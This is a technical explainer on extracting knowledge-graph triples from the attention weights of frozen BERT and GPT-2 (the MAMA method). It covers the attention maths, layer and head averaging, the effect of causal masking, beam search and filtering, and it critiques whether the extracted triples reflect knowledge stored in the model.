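# Reading facts from the attention weights of a frozen language model, and when the reading misleads

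## Attention weights, triples and the claim that attention stores knowledge

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from a large body of text. As it processes a sentence, it computes attention weights, numbers that set how much each word draws on each of the others. Wang, Liu and Song (2020) proposed reading facts from these weights in *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs*. They ran sentences such as "Dylan is a songwriter" once through a pretrained model and searched the attention weights for the words that connect two things in the sentence, here "Dylan" and "songwriter". The search returns "is", which gives the structured fact (Dylan, is, songwriter). The model was frozen, meaning that they used it as released, with no further training.

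Wang and colleagues named the procedure MAMA, for "Match and Map". The matching step finds the facts, and the mapping step translates them into the vocabulary of an existing database. They intended MAMA as a way to build databases of facts with very little human work, since building them largely by hand is expensive. They also offered it as a way to see what a language model has learned. Whether it can do this depends a good deal on what an attention weight is.

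### How a transformer processes a sentence

Wang and colleagues worked with BERT, which Google released in 2018, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Both are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), Jurafsky and Martin still call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models.

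A transformer first splits text into tokens. Most common words are one token each, and rarer words break into several. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates them in two steps. In the attention step, the only one that moves information between tokens, each token's vector takes in information from the vectors of other tokens. The MLP layer, or feed-forward layer, then processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets any negative numbers in the result to zero (in the original design) and multiplies by a second matrix.

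That step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different connections between words. The smaller of the two standard BERT models has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in all.

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how strongly the first draws on the second. The value is the information that gets passed along. If $Q$ holds the queries of all tokens, one per row, and $K$ holds the keys, the attention matrix is

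$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^T$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Softmax works on one row at a time: it raises $e$ to the power of each number and divides by the row's total, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ is there for training. With long vectors the dot products tend to grow large, and softmax then responds so little to small changes that the model learns slowly.

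Take the three words "Dylan writes songs", treat each as one token, and let $d = 4$. Suppose the query of "Dylan" has dot products of 2, 4 and 2 with the keys of the three words (the numbers are invented). Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 1, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 2.72, with a total of 12.83, so the attention weights are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. If the dot products are 2, 0 and 4 for "writes" and 0, 2 and 2 for "songs", the full attention matrix looks like this:

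| Query token | Key: Dylan | Key: writes | Key: songs | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| writes | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| songs | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Each row shares out a total of 1 among the tokens. The columns have no such constraint, and "songs" receives 1.30 altogether. The matrix isn't symmetric either: "Dylan" gives "writes" a weight of 0.58 and gets 0.24 back. (Wang and colleagues print their matrices the other way round, with the query tokens across the top, so in their examples it is the columns that share out the total.)

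The attention head then uses these weights to average the values. The new information for "Dylan" is 0.21 times its own value, plus 0.58 times the value of "writes", plus 0.21 times the value of "songs". An output matrix combines the results of all the attention heads in the layer, and the layer adds the combination to the token's existing vector.

BERT computes the whole table, because its training task is to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-2 learns to predict the next word, so its tokens must not draw on later ones. The model therefore replaces the scores for later tokens with minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. With the same dot products, "Dylan" would then give itself a weight of 1, and "writes" would give 0.73 to "Dylan" and 0.27 to itself. Only the last row would stay the same, because no token comes after it.

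### Parameters and attention weights

The query, key, value and output matrices are parameters, as are the two matrices in each MLP layer. Training sets their values, and in a frozen model they are the same for every sentence. The model computes the other numbers in this calculation, including the attention matrix, separately for each sentence.

The formula shows this more clearly with the parameters written out. Let $X$ be the table of token vectors that enters a layer, and let $W^Q$ and $W^K$ be the query and key matrices of one attention head. Then $Q = XW^Q$ and $K = XW^K$, and so

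$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{X\,W^Q (W^K)^T X^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The two matrices in the middle, $W^Q$ and $W^K$, come from training. The $X$ on either side comes from the sentence, as transformed by the earlier layers. If "Dylan hates songs" goes through the same frozen model, $W^Q$ and $W^K$ stay the same but the attention matrix changes. In BERT, even the weight between "Dylan" and "songs" generally changes, because the weights on the three tokens must sum to 1.

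The difference also shows in size. In the original transformer, the query matrix of one attention head has 512 × 64 = 32,768 entries, whatever the input. The same head's attention matrix has 9 entries for a three-token sentence and 400 for a twenty-token sentence.

An attention matrix still reflects what the model has learned. Training shaped $W^Q$ and $W^K$, and a model with different parameters would produce different weights for the same sentence. Each attention weight depends on both the parameters and the input, and we can't tell from a single weight how much each contributed.

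Researchers often say "weights" when they mean parameters, but an attention weight is not a parameter. Wang, Liu and Song (2022) mixed up the two in *IELM*, where they returned to the method after two years and described their system as decoding relations with "the parameters (i.e., attention scores)" of the model. Those attention scores are the attention weights of the formula above. *Mixture-of-Top-k Attention* (2026), a paper on more efficient attention, makes a similar distinction between "slow weights" and "fast weights". Slow weights are the parameters, which stay fixed after training and encode lasting knowledge, while fast weights are temporary values that depend on the input and act as a short-term memory. The fast weights in that paper are the keys and values, but attention weights are just as temporary.

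### Triples, knowledge graphs and open information extraction

MAMA outputs a set of triples. A triple is a fact in the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), so "Santiago is the capital of Chile" becomes (Santiago, capital of, Chile). The order matters because swapping the head and tail entities would make Chile the capital of Santiago.

A knowledge graph is basically a large collection of triples that forms a network, with entities as the nodes and relations as the labelled links between them. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines it broadly as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world. *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines it more formally as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of facts, where each fact is a triple. To follow MAMA, it is enough to think of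 a knowledge graph as a database of triples with standard names. The main example is Wikidata, the public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia.

The standard names remove ambiguity. "Dylan" in a sentence could mean the singer or the poet Dylan Thomas, but the Wikidata entry Q392 refers only to Bob Dylan. Relations have identifiers too. In Wikidata, the fact that Dylan is a songwriter links Q392 to Q753110 (songwriter) through P106 (occupation). To add this fact from a sentence, a program must not only find the word "is" but also work out that it means "has the occupation" there.

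Open information extraction, which stops before that job, extracts triples from text with the relations in the text's own words, without a predefined list of permitted relations. From the sentence "Dylan was born in Minnesota, and was awarded Nobel Prize", an extractor should produce (Dylan, born in, Minnesota) and (Dylan, awarded, Nobel Prize). Older extractors rely on handwritten grammatical patterns, and many newer ones learn from sentences labeled with the correct triples.

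An extractor is meant to report what the text states. If a sentence states that Dylan was born in Lisbon, then (Dylan, born in, Lisbon) is a correct extraction, even though the claim is false.

Stored knowledge here means a fact that the model can produce when the input does not state it. For example, the prompt "Dante was born in" followed by a gap does not contain the answer. If the model fills the gap with "Florence", the information must have come from its parameters, because the output depends only on the input and the parameters. Prompts of this kind are called closed-book questions. The definition does not specify whether the parameters responsible are in the attention heads or the MLP layers. It also does not restrict how the model arrives at the answer, so a lucky association between two names can be enough to pass a single test.

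### Where the method came from

The first of two background findings from 2019 concerned stored knowledge. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned triples from Wikidata and other sources into sentences with a missing word and had frozen models fill the gap. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word. The larger BERT model ranked the right word first for roughly a third of the Wikidata facts, about as often as a conventional system that built its own database from relevant sentences. Petroni and colleagues attributed this to "the knowledge present in the weights of existing pretrained models", and by weights they meant parameters. They cautioned that BERT might only have learned which names tend to occur together. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, questioned much more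 strongly whether such models were reliable sources of facts.

The second finding, about attention weights, came from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). The study treated each of the 144 attention heads in the smaller BERT model as a crude grammar tool. For any given word, it took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's answer, then compared the answers with experts' grammatical annotations of newspaper sentences. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best simple rule, which always picks the word two places to the left. This was striking because nobody had trained BERT on grammar, but no single head did well across all grammatical relations together. The best reached 34.5%, against 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word.

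Grammar is close to the kind of fact that goes into a triple. In "Dylan writes songs", the verb is also the relation between the two entities, so an attention head that connects verbs with their objects already picks out part of the triple. Clark and colleagues limited their claims to grammatical structure and which expressions refer to the same thing.

The following year, Wang, Liu and Song started from the premise that pretrained models learn facts from their training text and store them. They assumed more specifically that the attention matrices hold these facts, and searched them because they are "the container of the knowledge" in the model. In the next sentence, they noted that the matrices come from running the model over the sentence being analyzed.

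Wang and colleagues also compared MAMA with the gap-filling method of Petroni and colleagues, in which the model supplies one missing word. MAMA produces the whole triple from a sentence, which Wang and colleagues saw as an advantage because it made the knowledge explicit and needed no hand-written prompt for each relation. However, a gap-filling prompt leaves out the tail entity, while MAMA's search picks among words already in its input, which include the head entity, the tail entity and the words for the relation.

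### Two claims

Work on MAMA makes two claims, often in the same paragraph:

- (a) Attention weights help to find relations that a sentence states.
- (b) The triples that come out are knowledge stored in the model.

Claim (a) makes MAMA a tool for open information extraction and can be checked by comparing the triples with what the sentences state. Claim (b) makes it a tool for examining the model, so checking this claim requires removing the sentence and testing whether the model can still produce the fact.

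Wang and colleagues connected the two with an argument about coverage. A model trained on a very large body of text has picked up a great deal of general knowledge, so it will often already hold the facts in a new document. On this view the search matches the document against the model's memory, which is why they called the step "Match". They gave each candidate triple a score, called the matching degree, based on the attention weights along the search path, and discarded triples with low scores as poorly matched to the model's knowledge. Someone who accepts only claim (a) can use the same score and cut-off, but would take a low score to mean that the words are weakly connected in that sentence.

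Both claims appear again in the 2022 paper. Wang and colleagues openly presented the method as an extraction system that needs no training examples, and compared it with other extractors. They also wrote that the benchmark tests the relational information "stored in pre-trained LMs", and that the scores are a lower bound on what the models know. They said larger models scored higher because they store more. Under claim (a) alone, the same improvement could mean that larger models are better at working out how the words of a sentence fit together.

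Neither claim implies the other. A model could pick out the right relation in a sentence about a village that a novelist invented after the model was trained, so it cannot have stored the fact. It could also complete "Dante was born in" correctly every time, even if its attention weights lead the search to the wrong word when it is given the full sentence.

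## Reducing a model's attention to one matrix per sentence

MAMA's search starts at the head entity and moves from word to word along large attention weights until it reaches the tail entity. This requires a single matrix with one number per pair of words, but BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, produces 144 attention matrices for every sentence, and the largest GPT-2 model produces 1,200. Wang and colleagues kept only the last layer and averaged its attention heads, which is simple but discards most of the numbers.

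### From pieces of words to whole words

The matrices have one row per token, but the search works with words. In the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues used, BERT split about 8% of the words into several tokens. Names are often rare words, so it probably splits a larger share of the entities in triples.

Clark and colleagues merged the pieces with a rule that depends on the direction. For the attention weight going to a split word, they added up the weights of its pieces. For the attention weight coming from a split word, they took the mean over its pieces. If word $a$ consists of the tokens $S_a$ and word $b$ of the tokens $S_b$, the merged weight with $a$ as the query is

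$$A_{\text{word}}(a,b) = \frac{1}{|S_a|}\sum_{i \in S_a}\sum_{j \in S_b} A_{ij}$$

where $|S_a|$ is the number of tokens in $a$. With this rule every word still shares out a total of 1.

*Attention Understands Semantic Relations* (Chizhikova, Murzakhmetov and colleagues, 2022) used the mean for all pieces instead. The choice can change the result. Suppose the tokenizer splits "songwriter" into "song" and "writer", and "Dylan" gives 0.30 to "is", 0.20 to "song" and 0.25 to "writer" (invented numbers). Adding the pieces gives "songwriter" 0.45, so a search that follows the largest weight goes straight to the tail entity and finds no relation. The mean is 0.225, so the search goes to "is" first. But the mean also makes every long name look less important to the model than it is.

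The 2020 paper on MAMA does not mention this step. In their 2022 follow-up, Wang and colleagues wrote that they merge subwords into words and use only word-level attention, but they did not give the rule.

### The last layer and the mean

Wang and colleagues chose the layer and the way of combining attention heads with a small experiment on BERT-base. They tuned these settings on a random 20% of the query entities in TAC KBP, a 2013 evaluation in which a system searches documents to complete triples about given entities (the query entities). They compared settings by F1, which combines the share of returned triples that are correct with the share of correct triples that the system finds. The last layer scored higher than the mean of all layers, and within the last layer, the mean over attention heads scored higher than the maximum. They then used the same settings for all six models they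 tested, including GPT-2 models with up to 48 layers.

They explained the first result by saying that lower layers hold low-level linguistic knowledge, which matters less for facts. That may be true, but they can't conclude it from this experiment, because the last layer was the only one they tested on its own. A simpler explanation is that averaging over all layers favours neighbouring words, whatever those words are. Clark and colleagues found nine attention heads in the first eight layers of BERT-base that put more than half of their weight, on average, on the token just before or just after the current one. Leaving these heads out of the average should help the search even if the last layer holds no more facts than the others.

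For the second result, Wang and colleagues argued that a token often gives large weights to several specific tokens, and that the mean is more sensitive to this. The mean and the maximum can favour different words. Suppose one of the 12 attention heads in a layer gives the verb 0.80 and the next word 0.05, while the other 11 give the verb 0.05 and the next word 0.15. The mean is 0.11 for the verb and 0.14 for the next word, so the search misses the verb. The maximum is 0.80 for the verb and 0.15 for the next word, so the search finds it. If the one strongly focused head always gives its large weight to the next word instead, the maximum always selects the next word, while that head has little effect on the mean. Which operation works better depends on how many attention heads are focused on something useful.

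The filter that follows the search also complicates the comparison. MAMA discards triples whose matching degree, normalised by length, is below 0.005. The maximum of a set of weights is never smaller than their mean, so more triples pass the same cut-off when the matrix holds maxima. Wang and colleagues varied one setting at a time and kept the others at their defaults. Some of the mean's advantage could therefore come from a cut-off that suited it.

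### Which word is the query

The attention matrix isn't symmetric, so it matters which word of a pair is the query. Wang and colleagues illustrate the search with "Dylan is a songwriter". With "Dylan" as the query, the largest weight is 0.3, for "is", and with "is" as the query, the largest is 0.4, for "songwriter". In a left-to-right search, then, the query is always the earlier word and the key the later one.

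This works in BERT, but exactly these weights are zero in GPT-2, which masks later words. The invented weights for "Dylan writes songs" show what happens:

| Pair of words | BERT, earlier word as query | GPT-2, earlier word as query | GPT-2, later word as query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan, writes | 0.58 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Dylan, songs | 0.21 | 0 | 0.16 |
| writes, songs | 0.67 | 0 | 0.42 |

Because the values the search uses are all zero, every path scores 0. The search therefore cannot rank one word above another, and the cut-off removes every triple. Yet Wang and colleagues reported results for four sizes of GPT-2, and the largest beat both BERT models on TAC KBP.

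Wang and colleagues also ran the search from right to left, to catch sentences that mention the tail entity first. In that direction the later word is the query, so GPT-2 does have weights for the search to use. But the search then starts from the later entity, so "Dylan writes songs" would come out as (songs, writes, Dylan). Yet the triple they quote from the largest GPT-2 model, (Jacob, was, A Registered Mennonite), has its entities in the normal order, and the sentence it came from begins "Jacob was a registered Mennonite". So the program must either have read the opposite cells for GPT-2 or have swapped the entities afterwards.

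Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2022 follow-up mentions GPT-2's masking where it describes the search. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Information Extraction as a Unified Text-to-Triple Translation*, used the search only with BERT-large, so masking was not a problem for them. They let every noun phrase serve as both the start and the end of a search, regardless of its position. An unofficial version of MAMA, *language-models-are-knowledge-graphs-pytorch*, also uses BERT-large as its example, and its results are described as still quite noisy. Anyone repeating the GPT-2 experiments should first check which matrix cells the program reads.

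The cells to read are in the last column of the table, where the later word is the query. Using them makes the search possible but introduces a bias. In BERT, the search compares weights from a single word, which are on the same scale. In GPT-2, it would compare weights from different words, and a word near the start of the sentence divides its attention among fewer tokens. Suppose GPT-2 spread its attention evenly over "Dylan is a songwriter". Then "is" would give "Dylan" a weight of 1/2, "a" would give it 1/3 and "songwriter" 1/4. Starting from "Dylan", the search would pick "is", which looks like a success although the weights reflect only word order. Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens available to the query would cancel this effect, but Wang and colleagues mention no such correction. The first token of a text is also often an attention sink in models like GPT-2, meaning that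 it receives large weights despite contributing little content.

Even in BERT, it is not clear that the earlier word should be the query. Clark and colleagues found that the most accurate attention heads usually had the grammatically dependent word as the query. Subjects and objects both gave a large weight to their verb. In "Dylan writes songs", the useful weights therefore run from "Dylan" to "writes" and from "songs" to "writes". A left-to-right search reads the first of these correctly but then takes the weight from "writes" to "songs", which is in the wrong direction. A right-to-left search reads the object's weight correctly but makes the same mistake with the subject, taking the weight from "writes" to "Dylan".

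One solution is to use the attention weights in both directions. Chizhikova and colleagues represented a candidate triple by six weights from each attention head, covering both directions between the head entity, the relation word and the tail entity. They tried all 63 combinations of the six and got the best score with the full set. Leaving out even the least useful direction lowered F1 slightly, from 0.176 to 0.173. Sun, Shen and Lu (2022), in *Minimally-Supervised Relation Induction from Pre-trained Language Model*, averaged the two directions between a pair of entities. In GPT-2, where one of the two weights is zero, averaging would halve the other and leave the ranking of the words unchanged, including the bias towards early words.

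### What averaging the attention heads loses

Taking the mean makes sense if the attention heads in a layer are about equally useful, or if their errors cancel out. Evidence from grammar suggests that the heads are quite specialised. Besides the head that connects objects with their verbs, Clark and colleagues found one that linked the object of a preposition to the preposition with 76.3% accuracy, against 34.6% for the best rule based on position alone. A search must follow this kind of link in "born in Minnesota". The best head for subjects was right 58.5% of the time, against 45.5% for the positional rule. For all the relations they list, the best heads are in layers 4 to 9, and MAMA uses none of these layers. In the smallest GPT-2 model, too, attention follows grammatical links most closely in the middle layers, though the deepest layers connect the most distant words, which could help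 when two entities are far apart.

Clark and colleagues also tested attention heads in combination. Their simplest version learns how much to trust each attention head. To find the word that governs word $j$, it gives each candidate $i$ the probability

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k} \left(w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight that attention head $k$ computes with $i$ as the query and $j$ as the key. The coefficients $w_k$ and $u_k$ come from training on annotated sentences. MAMA's matrix amounts to a special case of this. If the search is at word $j$, it ranks the next words as the formula would with $u_k = 1/12$ for the 12 attention heads in BERT-base's last layer and zero for every other coefficient.

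A more elaborate version lets the coefficients depend on the two words, so that for "the" and "cat" it can give more weight to the attention head that is good at articles. This version picked the right governing word 77% of the time, more than twice as often as the best single attention head. Part of the gain comes from information about the words themselves. The trained attention weights also contribute, because the same method did substantially worse with a BERT whose layers had random parameters.

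However, attention heads that specialise in objects and prepositions may not also specialise in factual relations such as "place of birth". Chizhikova and colleagues tested this on BERT with T-REx, a data set that pairs Wikidata triples with sentences from Wikipedia. They kept only triples whose relation appears as a word in the sentence. They represented each candidate triple as a list of 864 numbers, made up of six attention weights from each of BERT's 144 heads. They trained two simple classifiers on these lists, one to detect whether the three words formed a triple and the other to identify which of 95 Wikidata relations it expressed.

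The first classifier was right 90.2% of the time on a balanced test set, and the second reached an F1 of 0.863. With a randomly initialised BERT, the figures fell to 49.8% and 0.018. So trained attention weights carry a lot of information about which relation a sentence expresses, usually enough to tell a birthplace from a place of burial. The classifiers more often confused close relations, such as writer, composer and screenwriter.

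Chizhikova and colleagues found that each relation had its own mixture of useful attention heads, with no strict match between heads and relation types. Related relations had similar mixtures. When they grouped the relations by mixture, family ties ended up near each other, as did a person's places and dates of birth and death. A plain mean doesn't match these mixtures because it weights all heads equally, but there is also no single "birthplace" head to use instead.

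They also tested each layer alone by setting the attention weights from all the others to zero. Layers 4 and 10 were the most informative. They concluded that an unsupervised method should not neglect any layer, and identified MAMA's use of the last layer as something to improve. Sun and colleagues similarly gave their classifier all the attention heads separately, because it is hard to say which head corresponds to which relation.

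Neither group ran MAMA's search with a different matrix, so we don't know how many more triples the search would find with one. Labelling three words that someone has already picked out is also much easier than finding them. When Chizhikova and colleagues ran their full system on raw text, F1 dropped to 0.176 at best. Sentence length was a large part of the problem. Sentences in the shortest group gave about 20 candidate triples each and an F1 of 0.46, while those of 20 to 40 tokens gave about 840 candidates each and an F1 of 0.10. Learning a better mixture of attention heads also requires labelled examples, which taking the mean does not.

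### Newer and larger models

Most of this work is on BERT. In 2024, Charpentier, Cugliari Duhalde and Guille tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. Their 2025 paper, *Alignements entre attention et sémantique dans des modèles de langues pré-entraînés*, compared BERT with more recent kinds of model, adding ModernBERT, which belongs to the BERT family, and three of Meta's Llama 3 models, which read from left to right like GPT-2.

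Each sentence came with an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph that records who did what to whom. For two tokens connected in the graph, a classifier predicted which of 15 relations, such as agent or theme, connected them, using only the frozen model's attention weights. One classifier used only the weights between the two tokens. The other, a graph neural network, also used weights involving other words in the sentence. In "think about your mother", for example, it could use the weights involving "about" to predict how "think" relates to "mother". The scores are averages over the 15 relations, so that common ones don't dominate, and guessing would score about 7%.

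| Model | Attention heads | Two tokens only | With other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 49.9% | 63.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 144 | 54.5% | 69.7% |
| ModernBERT-base | 264 | 58.1% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 62.4% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 64.4% | 66.0% |

With only two tokens, the larger models did better. They also gave the classifier more numbers, so the improvement doesn't prove that any single attention head was more informative. Adding the other words helped the small models most, and RoBERTa did better than a Llama model with seven times as many attention heads.

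Charpentier and colleagues concluded that masking later words makes it harder for a model to represent meaning in its attention weights. The comparison between GPT-2 and RoBERTa supports this, since the two are similar in size and RoBERTa did clearly better in both tests. The rest of the evidence is more mixed. The researchers wrote that RoBERTa and ModernBERT had the two best results overall, but the 3B Llama model came second in their figures.

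In a separate test of which of the two tokens was the source of the connection and which the target, GPT-2 was right 87% of the time and RoBERTa 86%, so masking does not hide a relation's direction. Some of GPT-2's success may come from word order, because the zeros in its matrix show which token comes first, and in English the agent usually precedes the verb.

In 2020, Wang and colleagues suggested using graph neural networks to extract better relation phrases from attention matrices. The French results suggest that the idea has merit, although naming a semantic role is a different task from picking out the words of a relation. The results also suggest that averaging the heads of a single layer may lose more useful information in current models. In the 8B Llama model, MAMA's method would average 32 attention heads and ignore the other 992.

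### Getting attention weights out of a current model

All of these methods need the model's attention weights. Wang and colleagues ran BERT and GPT-2 on their own servers with open software that can return every attention matrix. Researchers can do the same with any model whose parameters are public, such as Llama, but not with a closed model available only through an interface that returns text.

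Open models can also need extra work, because fast attention programs such as FlashAttention save memory and time by processing the matrix in small blocks and never storing all of it. To see the weights, a researcher has to switch to the slower standard calculation or recompute them from the queries and keys. This adds very little work for a single sentence, since the 8B Llama model produces about 410,000 attention weights for 20 tokens. For a document of 10,000 tokens it would produce about 100 billion, so it makes sense to split the text into sentences first, as MAMA does anyway.

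Some newer models don't use full attention in every layer, which causes a different difficulty. Layers that let each token attend only to nearby tokens aren't a problem if the sentence fits inside the window. Other layers replace attention with a running summary of the text so far, so they have no attention matrix to read. If a model's final layer is of this kind, researchers can't follow MAMA's rule of taking the last layer and have to choose another by experiment.

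## Searching the matrix for the words that relate two entities

Once a sentence has a single attention matrix, MAMA needs two entities to connect. Wang and colleagues used spaCy, an open-source program for analysing text, rather than the language model to mark the noun phrases in each sentence. They treated every pair as a possible head and tail entity.

### Choosing the pairs

The sentence "Dylan was born in Minnesota, and was awarded Nobel Prize" has three noun phrases and therefore three pairs, one of which, "Minnesota" and "Nobel Prize", has no stated relation. A sentence with eight noun phrases has 28 pairs, and most of them are usually unrelated. MAMA searches every pair, with no separate step for deciding whether the two entities are related, and relies on filters to remove the bad results.

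spaCy's *Linguistic Features* describes a noun chunk as a noun plus the words that describe it, for example "the lavish green grass". Articles and adjectives therefore end up inside the entities, which explains triples such as (Mike, was, A First-Rate Journalist). Sometimes the relation ends up there too. From a sentence about the baseball manager Sparky Anderson, MAMA extracted (Anderson, became, The Tigers' Manager). A more useful triple would be (Anderson, manager of, Tigers), but the search can't find it because "manager" is part of the tail entity.

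To find noun chunks, spaCy uses a dependency parser, a trained model that works out which word each word depends on grammatically. Wang and colleagues wrote that MAMA works "without relying on any extra linguistic features", and gave dependency parsers as an example of such features. Their claim is true of the search, but the choice of entities relies on spaCy's parser.

The parser has already found much of what the search is meant to find, which also matters for judging the method. For the sentence "Autonomous cars shift insurance liability toward manufacturers", spaCy lists each noun chunk with the word that governs it, which is "shift" for both "Autonomous cars" and "insurance liability". That is enough to write down (Autonomous cars, shift, insurance liability) without looking at any attention weights.

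### Building a path

The search builds a candidate triple one word at a time, using three actions:

- START puts the head entity into a new candidate with a matching degree of 0.
- YIELD finds the word with the largest attention weight from the current word, appends it to the candidate and adds the weight to the matching degree.
- STOP ends the search when the candidate reaches the tail entity.

Wang and colleagues used the weights below for "Dylan is a songwriter". Each row belongs to one query word, and the dashes mark cells that the search ignores so that it can't move backwards.

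| Query word | is | a | songwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| is | – | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| a | – | – | 0.2 |

The search starts at "Dylan" with a matching degree of 0. The largest weight in that row is 0.3, for "is", so the search adds "is" to the candidate. In the row for "is", "songwriter" has a weight of 0.4 and "a" only 0.2, so the search skips "a" and adds "songwriter", which brings the matching degree to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Since "songwriter" is the tail entity, the search stops and returns (Dylan, is, songwriter).

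The 2022 follow-up by Wang and colleagues has a similar example with a longer relation. In "Dylan was born in Minnesota", the search goes from "Dylan" to "born" (0.2), then to "in" (total 0.5) and then to "Minnesota" (total 0.7). It skips "was" and produces (Dylan, born in, Minnesota).

The last weight on the path, from the relation to the tail entity, counts towards the matching degree like the others, so a two-word relation has three weights in its score. This makes sense because a phrase should connect to both entities, but the score could then be high either because the phrase fits the pair or because its words attend strongly to each other.

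### Keeping more than one candidate

A search that always follows the largest weight can go wrong at the first word. MAMA therefore uses beam search. At each step, it extends every unfinished candidate with the $k$ words that have the largest weights, then keeps the $k$ best candidates overall.

Take "Dylan has often toured with the Grateful Dead", treat the last three words as one unit, and suppose the attention weights are as follows (the numbers are invented):

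| Query word | has | often | toured | with | the Grateful Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| has | – | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| often | – | – | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| toured | – | – | – | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| with | – | – | – | – | 0.40 |

With a beam size of 1, the search goes from "Dylan" through "has", "toured" and "with" to the tail entity, which gives the relation "has toured with". One of MAMA's filters requires the words of a relation to be adjacent in the sentence, but this relation skips "often". The filter removes the triple, and the program returns nothing for this pair.

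With a beam size of 2, the search also keeps "toured" at the first step:

| Step | Extended candidates | Best two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | has 0.20; toured 0.15 | has 0.20; toured 0.15 |
| 2 | has toured 0.38; has often 0.30; toured with 0.45; toured + tail entity 0.35 | toured with 0.45; has toured 0.38 |
| 3 | toured with + tail entity 0.85; has toured with 0.68; has toured + tail entity 0.58 | toured with + tail entity 0.85; has toured with 0.68 |
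| 4 | has toured with + tail entity 1.08 | has toured with + tail entity 1.08; toured with + tail entity 0.85 |

The "toured with" candidate is complete after the third step and stays in the beam while the other candidate finishes. The filter again removes "has toured with", but this time it leaves (Dylan, toured with, the Grateful Dead).

The unwanted candidate has the higher total because it includes one more weight. Attention weights are never negative, so an extra word cannot lower the total. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues divided the total by the length of the triple. Dividing by the number of weights on the path gives 0.85/3 = 0.28 for "toured with" and 1.08/4 = 0.27 for "has toured with", so "toured with" now scores higher.

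However, they mention this correction only where they discuss the cut-off for the matching degree. They describe the beam as ranking candidates by matching degree, and their worked example uses the plain total. If the beam compares plain totals, longer candidates that are still being extended can push out a short relation that is already complete. In their example, "Dylan is a songwriter", the path through both "is" and "a" scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7, the same as the path through "is" alone, so only the correction for length separates them.

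The search takes $O(k \cdot d)$ time, where $k$ is the beam size and $d$ is the number of steps in the longest path. With ten words between two entities, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to choose which words to visit, but a beam of 6 extends at most about 66 candidates. Wang and colleagues chose 6 because larger beams generally gave better results, but the improvement shrank as the computation grew. They did not try sizes above 6 because they wanted to save computation.

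The right-to-left search is meant for phrases such as "said Jason Forcier, a vice president at battery maker A123 Systems Inc.", where the correct triple in the evaluation has the company as the head entity and Forcier as the tail entity. A left-to-right search can only start from Forcier.

The second run fixes this but also produces many reversed triples. From "Bashardost left Pakistan for France in 1981", MAMA correctly extracted (Bashardost, left, Pakistan), but the right-to-left run also produces the candidate (Pakistan, left, Bashardost). Both triples have the same single-word relation, so the matching degree is the only way to tell them apart at this stage.

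### Three filters

After the search, MAMA applies three filters to each candidate:

| Filter | Setting | Example of a triple to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Matching degree | Above 0.005, after dividing by length | (Rolling Stone, wrote, pop song) |
| Frequency of the relation | At least 10 distinct pairs of entities across all the text | (Dylan, signed to Sam Peckinpah's film, Pat Garrett and Billy the Kid) |
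| Contiguity | All words of the relation next to each other in the sentence | (Rolling Stone, wrote challenged, conventions) |

Both Rolling Stone triples come from a sentence that quotes the magazine as writing that no other pop song "has so thoroughly challenged artistic conventions". The first triple is wrong because the magazine did not write a pop song, even though "wrote" is a valid relation. Wang and colleagues reported that the first triple's matching degree fell below a suitable cut-off, while that of (Dylan, is, songwriter) stayed above it. The second triple joins two verbs with different subjects, and the contiguity filter removes it regardless of its score.

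The frequency filter is meant to remove relations too specific to be useful elsewhere. It needs a large collection of text. If MAMA runs only on "Dylan is a songwriter", "is" occurs with only one pair of entities, so the filter removes the triple. The unofficial version of MAMA, *language-models-are-knowledge-graphs-pytorch*, comes with advice to use this filter on its output.

Two of the three filters, those for frequency and contiguity, are older than MAMA and do not use attention. Wang and colleagues (2022) credited them to ReVerb, the extractor that Fader, Soderland and Etzioni (2011) built in *Identifying Relations for Open Information Extraction* to reduce uninformative and incoherent extractions. ReVerb used one constraint on grammar and another on word choice. It scored more than twice as high as two earlier extractors on a measure that combines the correctness and coverage of the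 extracted triples, so rules of this kind can evidently improve extraction a lot on their own.

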